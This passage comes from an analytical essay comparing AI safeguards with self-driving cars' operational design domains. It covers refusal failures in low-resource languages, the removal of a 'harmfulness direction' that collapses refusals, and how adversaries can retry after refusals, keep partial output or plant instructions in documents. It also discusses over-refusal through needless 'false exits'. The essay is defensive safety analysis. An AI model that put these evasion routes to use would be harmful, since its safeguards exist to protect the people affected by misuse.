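| Yoruba | 43.5% (39.8%) | 66.6% (30.4%) | 20.8% (9.8%) |

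In Amharic, Qwen refused harmless requests slightly more often than harmful ones, so its refusals gave no protection. In Yoruba it refused far more harmful requests than in Amharic, but it refused harmless ones nearly as often, so many of those refusals probably had little to do with harm. Gemma did much better and still refused 86% of harmful requests in Swahili, so safeguards aren't necessarily weak in languages with little web text.

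The study is weaker evidence for the other half of the problem, that ability persists. Aziz and colleagues counted refusals, and an answer that isn't a refusal may still be useless. They also ran the multiple-choice knowledge test in Swahili, Amharic, Sinhala and Yoruba to check that their proposed repair did no damage. Before the repair, no model scored above 34.5% in any of these languages, and guessing among the four options would give 25%. In Amharic, Qwen scored 26.2% and Gemma 23.1%.

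These small models seem to have lost most of their measurable knowledge in the same languages in which they lost their refusals, so they are closer to the second invented case than the third. Somebody who asked Qwen for bomb-making instructions in Amharic would probably get an answer, but perhaps not one that worked. Claude Fable 5.1's average of 94.0% suggests that newer and larger models no longer have this accidental protection, so their safety depends much more on their refusals.

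Refusals have improved in some newer models too. The larger Qwen model in *How I Aligned Your Model* almost never failed on translated harmful prompts, even in Amharic. The prompts and scoring differed from those used for the smaller Qwen, but the contrast is so large that weak protection in Amharic can't be an unavoidable result of how models learn.

### Signs of harm that don't lead to a refusal

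Aziz and colleagues also asked why the refusals failed. One explanation, which they attribute to earlier research, is that models understand low-resource languages too poorly to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The alternative is that models do distinguish them internally, but this doesn't reliably lead to a refusal.

To separate these explanations, they examined the model's *activations*, the long lists of numbers that each layer of a model computes as it processes text. At one layer, let $\mu_H$ be the average activation for harmful prompts and $\mu_N$ the average for harmless ones. The difference gives a "harmfulness direction",

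$$v = \frac{\mu_H - \mu_N}{\lVert \mu_H - \mu_N \rVert}$$

and the score of a new prompt $x$ with activation $h(x)$ is its component along that direction:

$$s(x) = h(x)^\top v$$

The researchers calculated the direction from the ten high-resource languages alone. When they removed it from the activations in those languages, refusal of harmful prompts fell to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models. The direction therefore has a causal effect on refusal.

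They then used the same direction to score prompts in the other languages. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time, including in many cases where the model seldom refused. But harmful prompts scored lower overall in low-resource languages. A harmful Khmer request could score well above harmless Khmer requests and still fall short of the level at which the model usually refuses.

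If this is right, a small adjustment for each language should help, and it did. The researchers built a classifier on the high-resource data and adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each low-resource language. As the model replies, the method strengthens the harmfulness direction if the classifier labels the prompt harmful, and removes it otherwise. The average refusal rate for harmful prompts in the six low-resource languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while the rate for harmless prompts rose from 9.8% to 12.7%. Scores on the knowledge test barely changed.

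The models still answered a third of the harmful prompts, for different reasons. In Gemma, the classifier had mislabelled 94% of these prompts as harmless. In Qwen, the classifier had correctly labelled 68% of them as harmful, but the model answered even with the direction strengthened. The paper's title is therefore a little too simple, because missed harm accounts for some of the failures, though the paper makes a good case that it doesn't account for most of the original gap.

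This resembles Waymo's accident in San Antonio, where the car detected the floodwater but didn't stop. The result is fairly encouraging for developers, since 64 examples are much cheaper than a full safety data set in Khmer. It also means they can't assume a model is harmless in a language just because its refusals there are erratic.

This study's results may not generalise to larger models, because it tested only three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which are small and old by now. GPT-4o-mini classified which replies were refusals and agreed with human checkers 92.5% of the time. It more often counted a refusal that wasn't there than missed a real one, so the true refusal rates may be somewhat lower than reported.

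### The joint test by national institutes

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller gap. AI safety institutes and similar government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom jointly tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages: English, French, Mandarin Chinese, Cantonese, Japanese, Korean, Farsi, Malay, Telugu and Swahili.

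The institutes had more than 6,000 prompts translated from existing English collections, and native speakers checked the translations. The prompts concerned privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's instructions. Another AI model judged every response, and people who knew the language then reviewed its judgements. The institutes measured the share of responses that were "acceptable", meaning that they were relevant to the prompt and did not help anyone cause harm.

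Vij and colleagues don't reveal which model got which scores. One averaged 85.1% acceptable responses and stayed above 80% in every language, while the other averaged 73.7% and stayed above 60%. For both models, every language came within roughly 10 to 15% of English.

English was not the safest language in every category. On privacy, it scored about 8 points below the best other language in the first model and about 14 points below in the second. Scores were lowest for attempts to override instructions, where at least one model gave acceptable responses only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Swahili, even though Japanese and Korean are widely used. In Swahili, the two models differed by as much as 31 points in a single category, so the choice of model can matter more than the choice of language.

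Several differences in design could explain why Aziz and colleagues found a steeper fall. The joint test included only one language from their low-resource group, Swahili. The institutes also included some harmless prompts, which raise a model's score if it answers them properly. A response had to be relevant to count as acceptable, so the score measures ability as well as protection. Nonsensical replies were more common in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili, so some of the shortfall in those languages may be a loss of ability.

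The reviewers also found that in Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Swahili, the models sometimes began with a warning and then gave partial harmful instructions, a failure that a count of refusals can miss. The AI judge often accepted these replies because of the warning. It disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of responses in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, so an automated test without human checks can make safeguards look better than they are. Vij and colleagues treat their results as indicative because they relied mostly on single test runs and few reviewers.

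The developer of one of the two models officially lists only English, yet that model's results in the nine other languages were also within 10 to 15% of its English results. Its safeguards, like its ability, extended well beyond its declared scope.

Aziz and colleagues' figures for Llama 3.1 support the same conclusion. Meta supports eight languages for that model, including only five of the study's ten high-resource languages. Dutch, Polish, Russian, Chinese and Japanese are unsupported. The model refused 83.5% of harmful prompts on average across all ten, so it must have averaged at least 67% in the five unsupported languages, even if it refused every harmful prompt in the supported ones. In Amharic, which Meta doesn't support either, it refused under 10%.

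A declared scope is a poor guide to where protection ends. Languages outside it may be almost as well protected as those inside it, or hardly protected at all, and only testing each language can show which.

### What seven languages can show

Anthropic's published figures for Claude Fable 5.1 illustrate how much remains unknown after a test in a few languages. Anthropic tested the model with harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, covering 16 areas of its usage policy. Without a system prompt, 94.67% of responses were harmless. With the system prompt used on claude.ai, 99.53% were. The tests left out other safeguards that Anthropic uses in practice, such as real-time monitoring, and the company describes its grading as deliberately conservative.

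Both figures combine all seven languages. If each language had the same number of prompts, the highest failure rate that any one of them could have is seven times the combined rate, in the extreme case where the other six had no failures:

$$p_{\max} \le 7 \times 5.33\% \approx 37\%$$

With the website's instructions, the limit is $7 \times 0.47\%$, or about 3.3%, which rules out poor protection against requests like these in any of the seven languages on claude.ai. The first limit leaves open a serious weakness in one language, although nothing in the card suggests one. Anthropic attributes most of Fable 5.1's decline from the earlier Claude Opus 5 to requests about illegal substances. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, gives the same main reason for a slight decline in that model.

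*Section 8*, an online summary of part of the system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes the differences between the same seven languages as minimal. It reports that 97.84% of responses were harmless overall but gives no figure for any single language.

If the differences really are minimal in every Claude model, that would be good evidence that Claude's refusals don't depend on English wording. The seven languages use six scripts and belong to several unrelated families, so a safeguard that relied on particular words or letters would probably have failed in at least one.

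A clean result in the tested languages would be much weaker evidence about the languages that Anthropic didn't test. Suppose a developer picks seven languages at random from 200 and finds no problem in any of them. If 68 of the 200 were poorly protected, the developer would still have about a 5% chance of picking seven well-protected ones. So even a perfect result from a random sample couldn't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, that a third of the languages had weak safeguards.

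These seven languages are skewed toward the better-resourced ones. In Aziz and colleagues' grouping, English, French, Russian and Chinese are high-resource, Arabic, Hindi and Korean are in the middle group, and none is low-resource. For the three models Aziz and colleagues tested, refusals fell from 87.9% in the high-resource group to 78.9% in the middle group and 43.9% in the low-resource group. A developer who had tested only the upper two groups might reasonably have expected another modest decline in the third.

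Claude may well do better than that in Yoruba, given how much newer models have improved elsewhere. But outsiders can't tell, because Anthropic has published only Claude's average ability across a set of languages that includes Yoruba, not its refusal rate in Yoruba.

### Cars outside their domain

Cars also operate outside the conditions their makers designed them for, so this comparison may seem too favourable to them. On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot drove into the side of a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed while a person is supposed to watch the road. Tesla intended the steering function for limited-access roads, which have no crossing traffic, but it also operated on this highway.

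In 2017, the US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the lorry driver for failing to give way and the car's driver for relying too much on the automation. It also found that Tesla's design had contributed, because it let the driver disengage from driving for long periods and use Autopilot in ways that went against the company's guidance. The board recommended that manufacturers build in safeguards to limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

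A very similar crash followed in March 2019 in Delray Beach, Florida, where another Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing its path. This time the NTSB listed Tesla's failure to limit where drivers could use the system among the contributing causes. It also criticised NHTSA for having no way to check that manufacturers had such limits. According to the NTSB, Tesla held that such limits don't apply to driver assistance because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use it. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to add warnings and controls against misuse of Autopilot. NHTSA opened an inquiry in April 2024 into whether the remedy was adequate.

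Tesla, like Meta, wrote down the conditions it had designed for, sold or released a system that kept working outside them, and left the consequences to whoever used it there. The objection is therefore right that cars don't inherently satisfy the fourth premise. Driverless vehicles in the European Union satisfy it because the law requires them to detect the edge of their domain and stop there. Autopilot was under no such requirement in 2016, and its domain was little more than advice in a manual.

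Vehicles and language models still fail differently outside their domains. The NTSB found that Tesla had not designed Autopilot to identify a lorry crossing the car's path, and that the system didn't identify this one. The car kept its speed but lacked an ability it needed on that road. When a model receives a harmful request in a language its safeguards cover poorly, the danger comes from an ability the model still has.

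Greater competence outside the declared domain can make a car safer but a language model more dangerous. Autopilot would have been safer in Williston if it had been able to recognise crossing lorries. A model that learns better Amharic while its refusals in Amharic stay weak becomes more useful to someone who wants to build a bomb. But for a patient who asks about a dose in Amharic, the improvement adds safety, as it would in the car, because the model is more likely to answer correctly.

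## What a safe stop means for a vehicle and for a model

The fifth premise is that the system has a safe way to stop. If it always stopped at the edge of its domain, the abilities it kept beyond that edge would do no harm. A stationary car can't run anyone over, but robotaxis that stopped have twice caused serious trouble in San Francisco.

### Robotaxis stranded in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of the city, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a car may also send remote staff a request to confirm its choice. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many cars sent requests at once that the staff fell behind and cars waited in the street.

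Waymo recorded 1,593 stoppages, according to The Voice of San Francisco. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that each lasted at least two minutes, and one car may account for several. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, counts at least 63 cases in which somebody had to retrieve a car by hand. Waymo cars also delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout.

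One waiting car is a minor nuisance. The danger came from the number of cars waiting for the same staff. If cars send $\lambda$ requests a minute and staff can answer only $\mu$, the number waiting after $t$ minutes is

$$B(t) = (\lambda - \mu)\,t$$

Suppose staff can answer 20 requests a minute and cars send 30. After an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next to send a request will wait half an hour. At 19 requests a minute there would have been hardly any queue, so the service could run normally for years before anyone noticed the problem.

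Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault, and that Waymo should have suspended service earlier. He seems right about the cause. If so, a safety case that relies on cars stopping safely must also cover help desk staffing.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith doubts that such a pause should count as a minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state that the law requires. He argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that SAE's standard should set a minimum for how safe the stopped state must be. He adds that a car that simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't may belong at level 3, the level that can rely on a person to take over. The draft of the new United Nations rules had a similar gap. According to SAE's comment on it, *ADS* (2026), manufacturers would not have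 to report a car that reached its stopped state in an unsafe place.

Waymo addressed the problem by making its cars stop less. Wang reports that the company can now notify the whole fleet of a regional power outage, so that cars can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out without human confirmation.

The car in San Antonio that led to Waymo's flood recall had driven into floodwater. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that on 18 November 2026, a Waymo in San Francisco stopped in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the only passable lanes. Other drivers steered into deeper water to get round it, according to a San Francisco Chronicle passage quoted by Slashdot. Another passenger spent half an hour on a flooded street while three specialists tried to move her car remotely.

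Stopping was still better than driving into the water. Elsewhere in the city that morning, firefighters rescued two people from cars stuck in floodwater. But stopping shifted some of the Waymo's risk onto the drivers around it.

It is safest to stop a car before it sets out. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service*, Waymo had reduced its fleet ahead of the storm but didn't pause the service until about 11 a.m., some 40 minutes after the scene on Oak Street. Before the next storm, the company agreed to pause in advance, St. Clair (2026) reports in *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*.

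### Refusing a request

For a model, the nearest thing to pulling over is refusing. In some ways this is a much better stop than a car's, because a model can refuse before it has written a word, while a car needs time and road to brake. Refusals also don't obstruct anyone the way stopped cars obstruct traffic, even if a million happen at once.

A refusal can still come too late. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, explains that a classifier may cut off an answer after the model has sent part of it. The guide tells developers to discard the partial text, but an adversary can keep it.

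The larger difference is that a vehicle in a minimal risk condition has to stay there until the cause has gone, while the cause of a refusal is the request's wording, which the sender can change in seconds. The model usually receives the earlier messages in a conversation with each new one, so the refused request may still affect its next reply. But if the sender opens a new conversation, the model won't receive the refused request unless the system has kept a record of it elsewhere.

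Each refusal also shows an adversary that one wording failed, and it may show why. Anthropic's refusals to developers name the policy area that set off the classifier, such as "cyber" or "bio", so a sender knows which part of the request to disguise.

Hiding the reason also causes problems. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, some of its safeguards against *distillation* (training a rival model on another model's answers) altered responses without notifying the user. Researchers objected that this could distort their evaluations. Anthropic apologised and made the safeguards visible, although WinBuzzer (2026) notes that visible ones may be easier to probe. A car that stops because of rain doesn't face this choice, because turning on its hazard lights doesn't make the rain worse.

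Unlimited retries don't guarantee success, however. In its launch announcement, Anthropic reports that outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a *universal jailbreak*, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. In another test, an automated attacker had 400 turns to complete a short hacking task and could restart or rewind whenever the safeguards blocked it. Fable 5 resisted better than Anthropic's earlier public models. These results are encouraging, but they depend on classifiers withstanding each new attempt, whereas a parked car is safe from the flood ahead even if its flood detector is mediocre.

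Stopping is also harder for an agent that is partway through a job. Suppose the tenant in Berlin asks her agent to switch her electricity supplier. It cancels the old contract, then opens a photographed letter from the new supplier, and a scope gate stops it because the letter is in an undeclared language. No single action was dangerous, but she now has no contract. A car that has to stop just as it reaches a level crossing has a similar problem, and should clear the tracks first. The agent would need to finish the switch or restore the old contract, and either would require it to keep working after the gate had triggered.

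Anthropic's guide shows how easily work can be lost when a model stops. If a classifier interrupts a streamed answer and a second model takes over, the second model receives only the text written so far, without other output such as the first model's calls to outside software. A refusal also technically counts as a successful response, so a monitoring system that looks for errors will miss it. If one agent in a team stops, the others may carry on without its part of the work.

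### Claude Fable 5's fallback

Claude Fable 5 has a fallback between answering and refusing. Its classifiers detect requests about certain subjects and pass them to a less capable model, and the user sees a notice. At launch, the subjects were cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, and the fallback model was Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

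This fallback is more like a car slowing to walking pace than pulling over. It is safer because the second model can do less. On cybersecurity tests, Anthropic found that Fable 5 with its classifiers active performs about as well as Opus 4.8. Biology requests now go to Opus 5, which can't give a malicious user as much help, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The fallback reduces harm by making any harmful answer less useful, whereas a refusal withholds the answer. It therefore partly restores the loss of ability outside the domain that the fourth premise requires.

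The fallback to a substitute model also copes well with overload. If that model is too busy, the developer's software receives the refusal instead. Waymo's system did not cope with overload in the blackout, when a shortage of staff left cars standing in junctions.

The fallback keeps only a weak record. In Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays with the substitute, but the user can switch back at any time. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that editing the message before retrying often helps. That is reasonable advice for a biology student whom the classifier stopped by mistake, but an adversary can follow it too. For developers who have set up the fallback, the system stores for about an hour which model took over a conversation, mainly to avoid paying for another attempt that would probably fail.

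Anthropic's other measures against persistent attackers include keeping Fable 5's traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests, and charging for some refused requests to make large-scale attacks more expensive. These measures discourage repeated attempts, but they don't keep the system stopped.

Subject matter triggers the fallback. The developer guide lists five categories of refusal: cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing models, extraction of the model's reasoning, and general harms. None of them is a language or a modality. A developer who wanted a language to trigger the fallback would first need a gate that recognised undeclared languages in everything the model reads. The gate could go where Anthropic's classifiers already check files, search results and typed messages, but it would have the same trouble with mixed languages, dialects and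 codes as language identifiers do.

The developer would also need a substitute that is safer in the language concerned, which is harder to find than one that knows less biology. A less capable model may still know enough Amharic to be dangerous and refuse even less often than the model it replaces. A model that can barely use Amharic is safe but useless to a patient who asks about a dose. A model with good refusals in Amharic would work, but the developer would have to test for them in Amharic, and the original problem was that this evidence was missing. A language fallback could still make sense temporarily after a new release, if the developer had tested the older model in Amharic but not yet the new one.

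### Who bears the cost of needless stops

A *false exit* is a stop that prevents no harm. Anthropic accepted many of these when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Two months later, a more precise classifier cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. In cybersecurity, false exits increased for a time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that a new classifier blocked one reported attack technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged routine coding and debugging more often. Independent testers had already seen every prompt from one programming benchmark fall back, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*.

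Most of these users could still get an answer from another strong model, and Anthropic could reduce the false exits by training its classifier to distinguish harmless from dangerous biology. A language gate can't improve in this way, because even one that recognised Amharic perfectly would block requests for recipes along with requests for bombs.

Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 messages a day in undeclared languages, 10 of them harmful. A gate that stops 95% of both kinds will block about 9,490 harmless messages and 9 or 10 harmful ones, or roughly a thousand false exits for each harmful request it stops. Some of the people who sent the harmful requests will then translate them into a declared language and try again. The gate still helps, because it moves them to a language in which the developer has tested the refusals.

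Harmless senders can also use a translator, so a gate doesn't have to cut them off completely. But they have to translate every question, and a patient who can't read English can't check whether the translation changed her dose. An adversary can tolerate a clumsy translation because only one attempt has to work.

Stopped vehicles burden different people than a language gate would. During the blackout, Waymo's stopped cars burdened firefighters and other drivers. The head of the city's emergency department complained in testimony reported by Futurism that police and firefighters were becoming "default roadside assistance". When Waymo pauses for a storm, everyone in the area loses the service until the weather clears. A language gate would turn away the same people every day until the developer tested their language. Waymo has a reason to resume service quickly because it loses fares while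 its cars are parked, but a developer may lose very little by leaving a small language untested for years.

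## What can be kept, and what must be added

A robotaxi company uses its operational design domain to record where its safety evidence comes from and to limit where its cars drive. An AI developer's list of twelve languages on a product page only records where the evidence comes from, because the model still answers in all the others. The list is worth keeping, as long as nobody mistakes it for a limit on use.

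### A record of the evidence

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) quotes a British defence standard that ties every safety case to "a specific operating environment". The developer of a public chatbot doesn't control that environment but does know the test environment, so a useful declaration would describe the tests. For the Berlin tenant's agent, the developer might declare that it sent one named version of the model 500 harmful requests as typed text in each of English, German and Turkish, and 500 as photographs of English writing. Anyone could then see that the developer hadn't tested a photographed Turkish letter, which would be hidden if the declaration were only "supports three languages and two modalities".

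Safety evidence for the declared conditions doesn't apply outside them. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on AI agents, argues that once a system leaves its operational design domain, every guarantee that depended on the domain lapses, whatever the system is physically able to do. Its example is a robot that could navigate a crowded hospital corridor but isn't permitted there at certain hours. Similarly, if Amharic is outside the declared languages, a model that reads it well has no better safety case in Amharic than one that can't read it at all. But a hospital can keep the robot out by locking the corridor, while a list of supported languages doesn't prevent a model from being used in others.

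The declaration should also separate languages the developer hasn't tested from those it has tested and found weak. If the developer knows the model is weak in Amharic, it should fix the weakness or block the language now, but if it doesn't know how the model performs in Sinhala, it should test that first. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) makes a comparable distinction for subject matter, dividing text into a target domain, material that needs active protection, and everything else. For a medical assistant, medical answers are the target and advice on tax fraud needs active protection. Poetry is harmless, but it might also need protection if enough users requested it to strain the system.

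Such a declaration shows adversaries where to look, though it probably doesn't help them much, since they can try ten languages in a few minutes. A developer could still reasonably give the list of known weaknesses to a regulator and publish only the list of what it has tested.

### When the full analogy holds

Let $A$ be the set of inputs that can reach a model, $C$ the set it can understand and act on, and $E$ the set for which there is good safety evidence. A declared domain supports a claim about the whole system in use when

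$$A \cap C \subseteq E$$

That is, the evidence covers everything the model can both receive and act on. A developer can enlarge $E$ by testing more languages, or can shrink $C$ or $A$.

A postal company could shrink $C$ by training a small classifier from scratch to sort Danish and Swedish complaints into six categories. Someone who asks it in Amharic how to build a bomb gets only a category number, and the worst it can do is misfile a complaint. Instructing a general-purpose model to sort complaints would not shrink $C$, because the model would keep its other abilities.

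A museum kiosk can shrink $A$. Suppose visitors choose English or Welsh and then make three choices from menus of 20 items each, and the software turns these choices into a request to a general-purpose model. There are

$$2 \times 20^3 = 16{,}000$$

possible requests. The museum can generate an answer to every one, have people check them, and store the approved versions. An adversary may pick any request on the list, but somebody has already checked the answer. All five premises hold well enough, even though the model behind the kiosk may know 200 languages. They stop holding as soon as the museum adds a box for free text or a camera that reads handwritten notes.

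Some systems need richer exchanges than a menu allows. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025) describes a converter that turns messages from outside agents into a closed vocabulary before an assistant receives them. A hotel's message might become a date, a price and one of four room types. An instruction hidden in the hotel's text can't reach the assistant as text, so the protection doesn't depend on the assistant refusing to follow it. The system learns the vocabulary from harmless conversations, so engineers don't have to write it by hand. But the converter still has to read the original message, so an attacker might cause the converter to pass on a wrong date or price. The hotel also can't report a broken lift if the vocabulary has no entry for one.

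A customer service page is harder to classify. Suppose a Finnish electricity supplier puts a general-purpose model behind a page written entirely in Finnish and declares its scope to be typed Finnish questions about bills. Most customers will keep to that scope, so tests in Finnish are good evidence about ordinary use. A separate assessment of this use, as Khlaaf recommends, would find the likely billing errors. But the text box also accepts Amharic, which the model can interpret, so an adversary who finds the page can use the general-purpose model outside the declared scope.

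Telling the model to stick to electricity is unlikely to be enough. *OffTopicEval* (2025), a multilingual benchmark, tested whether models set up for one purpose refuse questions outside it. Every model fell far short of refusing them reliably, although adding reminders to the prompt helped substantially. Those models are now out of date, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) sensibly makes out-of-scope advice an explicit target for testing. Its example is an assistant that should explain how a clinical research platform works but is asked about treatment.

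The supplier could make the page almost as constrained as the kiosk by restricting the model's output. If the model can only select one of 200 approved Finnish answers, a request for bomb-making instructions in any language will return one of those answers, such as a paragraph about tariffs. The page would be less helpful to customers with unusual problems, who would need to be transferred to a person. If the model can both receive and produce free text, the page should be treated like a public chatbot, and the supplier needs evidence about the model's general safeguards as well as its answers about bills.

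### Widening the scope only with evidence

Vehicle engineers enlarge an operational design domain only when they have evidence for the new conditions, and AI developers should keep that practice. Narrowing the scope helps AI developers less than it helps a robotaxi company, because a developer who removes Amharic from the list of supported languages is being more honest about the model but hasn't made it safer.

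*Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) calls for version control that records each change to a domain, the reason for it and who approved it. Reviewers then check that the change meets the safety criteria and creates no new risk. For a language model, an entry for Amharic would link to the tests that justified it and to the model version they were run on.

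A developer can also widen what a system accepts without adding a language. If the tenant's agent gains voice input, it may accept every spoken language the model understands, as well as sound from a television in the background. *LangSec*, a handout on a security method of the same name, warns against adding input features without working out how they affect the rest of the system.

Competence can also grow without anybody planning it, as when a new version of the model is better at Amharic. The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) partly deals with this. Developers of the most capable models can voluntarily follow the Code to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories must update their safety report if a material change in capabilities undermines their reasons for accepting the risk. When they change a model deliberately, they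 must finish the new assessment before releasing it. A large improvement in Amharic could reasonably require an update even if Amharic has never been on the developer's list. The chapter covers only *systemic risks*, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, so it wouldn't cover wrong advice about a patient's dose.

### Threat models and attack surfaces

A *threat model* describes who might attack a system, what they want and what they can do. An operational design domain has no place for one because the conditions it covers, such as rain, have no intent.

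The Code of Practice shows how specific a threat model can be. Its rules against model theft describe one kind of attacker as roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. Its rules on misuse are looser, requiring testers to be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the misusers in the developer's own risk scenarios. A developer could write something more definite, such as "one person with an ordinary account, free translation software and a week to spare". That description implies that testers have to try languages outside the declared scope, because translation software covers them.

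The *attack surface* is every input the system will process, whether or not the developer supports it. For the tenant's agent, it includes her typed requests, her scanned post, web pages, search results, replies from other software and the agent's saved notes. A declared scope usually describes only what the user sends.

*Language-theoretic security*, or LangSec, is a method for reducing this surface. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) sets out an early version. "Language" here means a precisely defined set of valid inputs, not a human language like Turkish. Programmers first write down exactly what counts as valid, then build a *recogniser* that rejects everything else before the rest of the program processes it. If a field accepts only dates written in digits as YYYY-MM-DD, the recogniser can reject both "next Tuesday" and a paragraph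 of Amharic without understanding either.

In *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, Momot, Bratus and colleagues trace input-handling bugs to two patterns. In one, the check is too weak to confirm what the program assumes about its input. In the other, two components interpret the same input differently, which security researchers call a *parser differential*. One example in the LangSec handout is an Android flaw in which the signature verifier and the installer unpacked the same app file differently, so the phone could install something other than what it had verified.

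A scope gate fails in the same way when its majority vote labels a mixed English and Amharic message as English and the model answers the Amharic part. LANGSEC's *The Tower of Babel* therefore requires the recogniser to match the input language in computing power. It adds that recognition is *undecidable* for some complex input languages, meaning no program can give the right answer for every input, and more checking or testing won't help.

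Human language is an even harder case. Nobody has a complete formal grammar of English, and a grammatical request can still be for bomb-making instructions. Applied strictly, LangSec would rule out free-text input to every public chatbot.

It is more useful for the software around the conversation. *CBCL* (2026) applies it to messages between AI agents, and cites von Hippel and Miyazono's argument that AI security is fundamentally a LangSec problem. They identify models' use of outside software as one of the main attack surfaces. If the tenant's agent could only write a date, a time and one of five labels to her calendar, an instruction hidden in a letter in any language could make the agent enter a false deadline, but couldn't make it send her bank details to a stranger.

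Another LangSec principle is that a program should finish checking an input before acting on any of it. If the tenant's agent had checked all the letters before cancelling her old electricity contract, it could have stopped while she still had a contract. This doesn't help with a letter that arrives the following week.

### Intended purpose, foreseeable misuse and Annex XI

The EU AI Act has two legal terms that fit this division between declared use and everything else. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines one of them, *intended purpose*, as the use a provider intends for an AI system, including "the specific context and conditions of use". The provider's instructions, advertising, sales material and technical documentation all count as evidence of it. A developer that advertises an assistant in twelve languages therefore provides evidence of its intended purpose, even if the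 manual is worded more cautiously.

*Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Researchers have published translation-based attacks since 2023, so developers can reasonably be expected to foresee them. The legal term is broader than the everyday meaning of "misuse" and could also cover a patient who asks about her dose in Amharic because nobody told her that the assistant was meant for twelve other languages.

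The Act defines these terms for AI systems, which would include a finished chatbot, but not for the models inside them. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act and GPAI* (2025) notes that "intended purpose" comes from product safety law and fits general-purpose AI awkwardly, because a product like ChatGPT has no single purpose. Testing for foreseeable misuse also leaves out attacks that nobody has thought of, so it is only a minimum.

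*Annex XI* of the Act lists what developers must document about the models themselves. It requires the "modality (e.g. text, image) and format of inputs and outputs", but it never mentions human languages. A developer could satisfy that item by stating that a model accepts text and images, without revealing whether its refusals work in Turkish. The annex also requires information about training and test data, including their scope and main characteristics. For models with systemic risk, it adds evaluation results and, where applicable, a description of adversarial testing. Developers could report languages under either heading, but the annex doesn't require them to.

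The *Model Documentation Form* that accompanies the Code of Practice has the same gap. It has boxes for text, image, audio and video inputs, with a maximum size for each. Language appears only as one example of what a developer might mention in a general description (recommended length 200 words) of its training, testing and validation data. Regulators can request that description, but the form doesn't mark it as information for companies that build products on the model. Under Annex XII, those companies learn the modality, format and maximum size of inputs, according to the European Commission.

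So the Finnish supplier could find out how large a photograph the model accepts, but not necessarily whether anybody has tested its refusals in Finnish. The Code's safety chapter also requires evaluations in the relevant modalities without mentioning languages, though its requirement that testers match real misusers should lead them to test in different languages anyway. Adding a row to the form that lists the languages of the refusal tests for each modality would fill most of this gap with very little extra work.

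### Splitting one claim into two

Suppose a developer announces that its general-purpose assistant is "safe in its 12 supported languages". This could mean that people who use it normally in those languages seldom come to harm, or that nobody can use it to harm others. These claims need different evidence, so the developer should make them separately.

| | Ordinary use | Misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | At most 1 typed conversation in 1,000 contains a seriously harmful error across the 12 languages, and at most 3 in 1,000 in any one of them | One person with an ordinary account, translation software and a week cannot get working bomb instructions |
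| Inputs covered | Typed text in the 12 languages | Everything the assistant accepts and can understand, declared or not |
| How results combine | Average weighted by traffic, plus a limit for each language | The worst result counts |
| Main evidence | Real conversations, graded by fluent speakers | Attacks by skilled testers who choose their own languages and channels |
| What refutes it | An error rate above either limit | One success by someone who fits the description |

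The numbers in the ordinary-use claim are invented, but they show how much testing such a claim needs. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of finding no errors in $n$ independent conversations is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to about 5% when

$$n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

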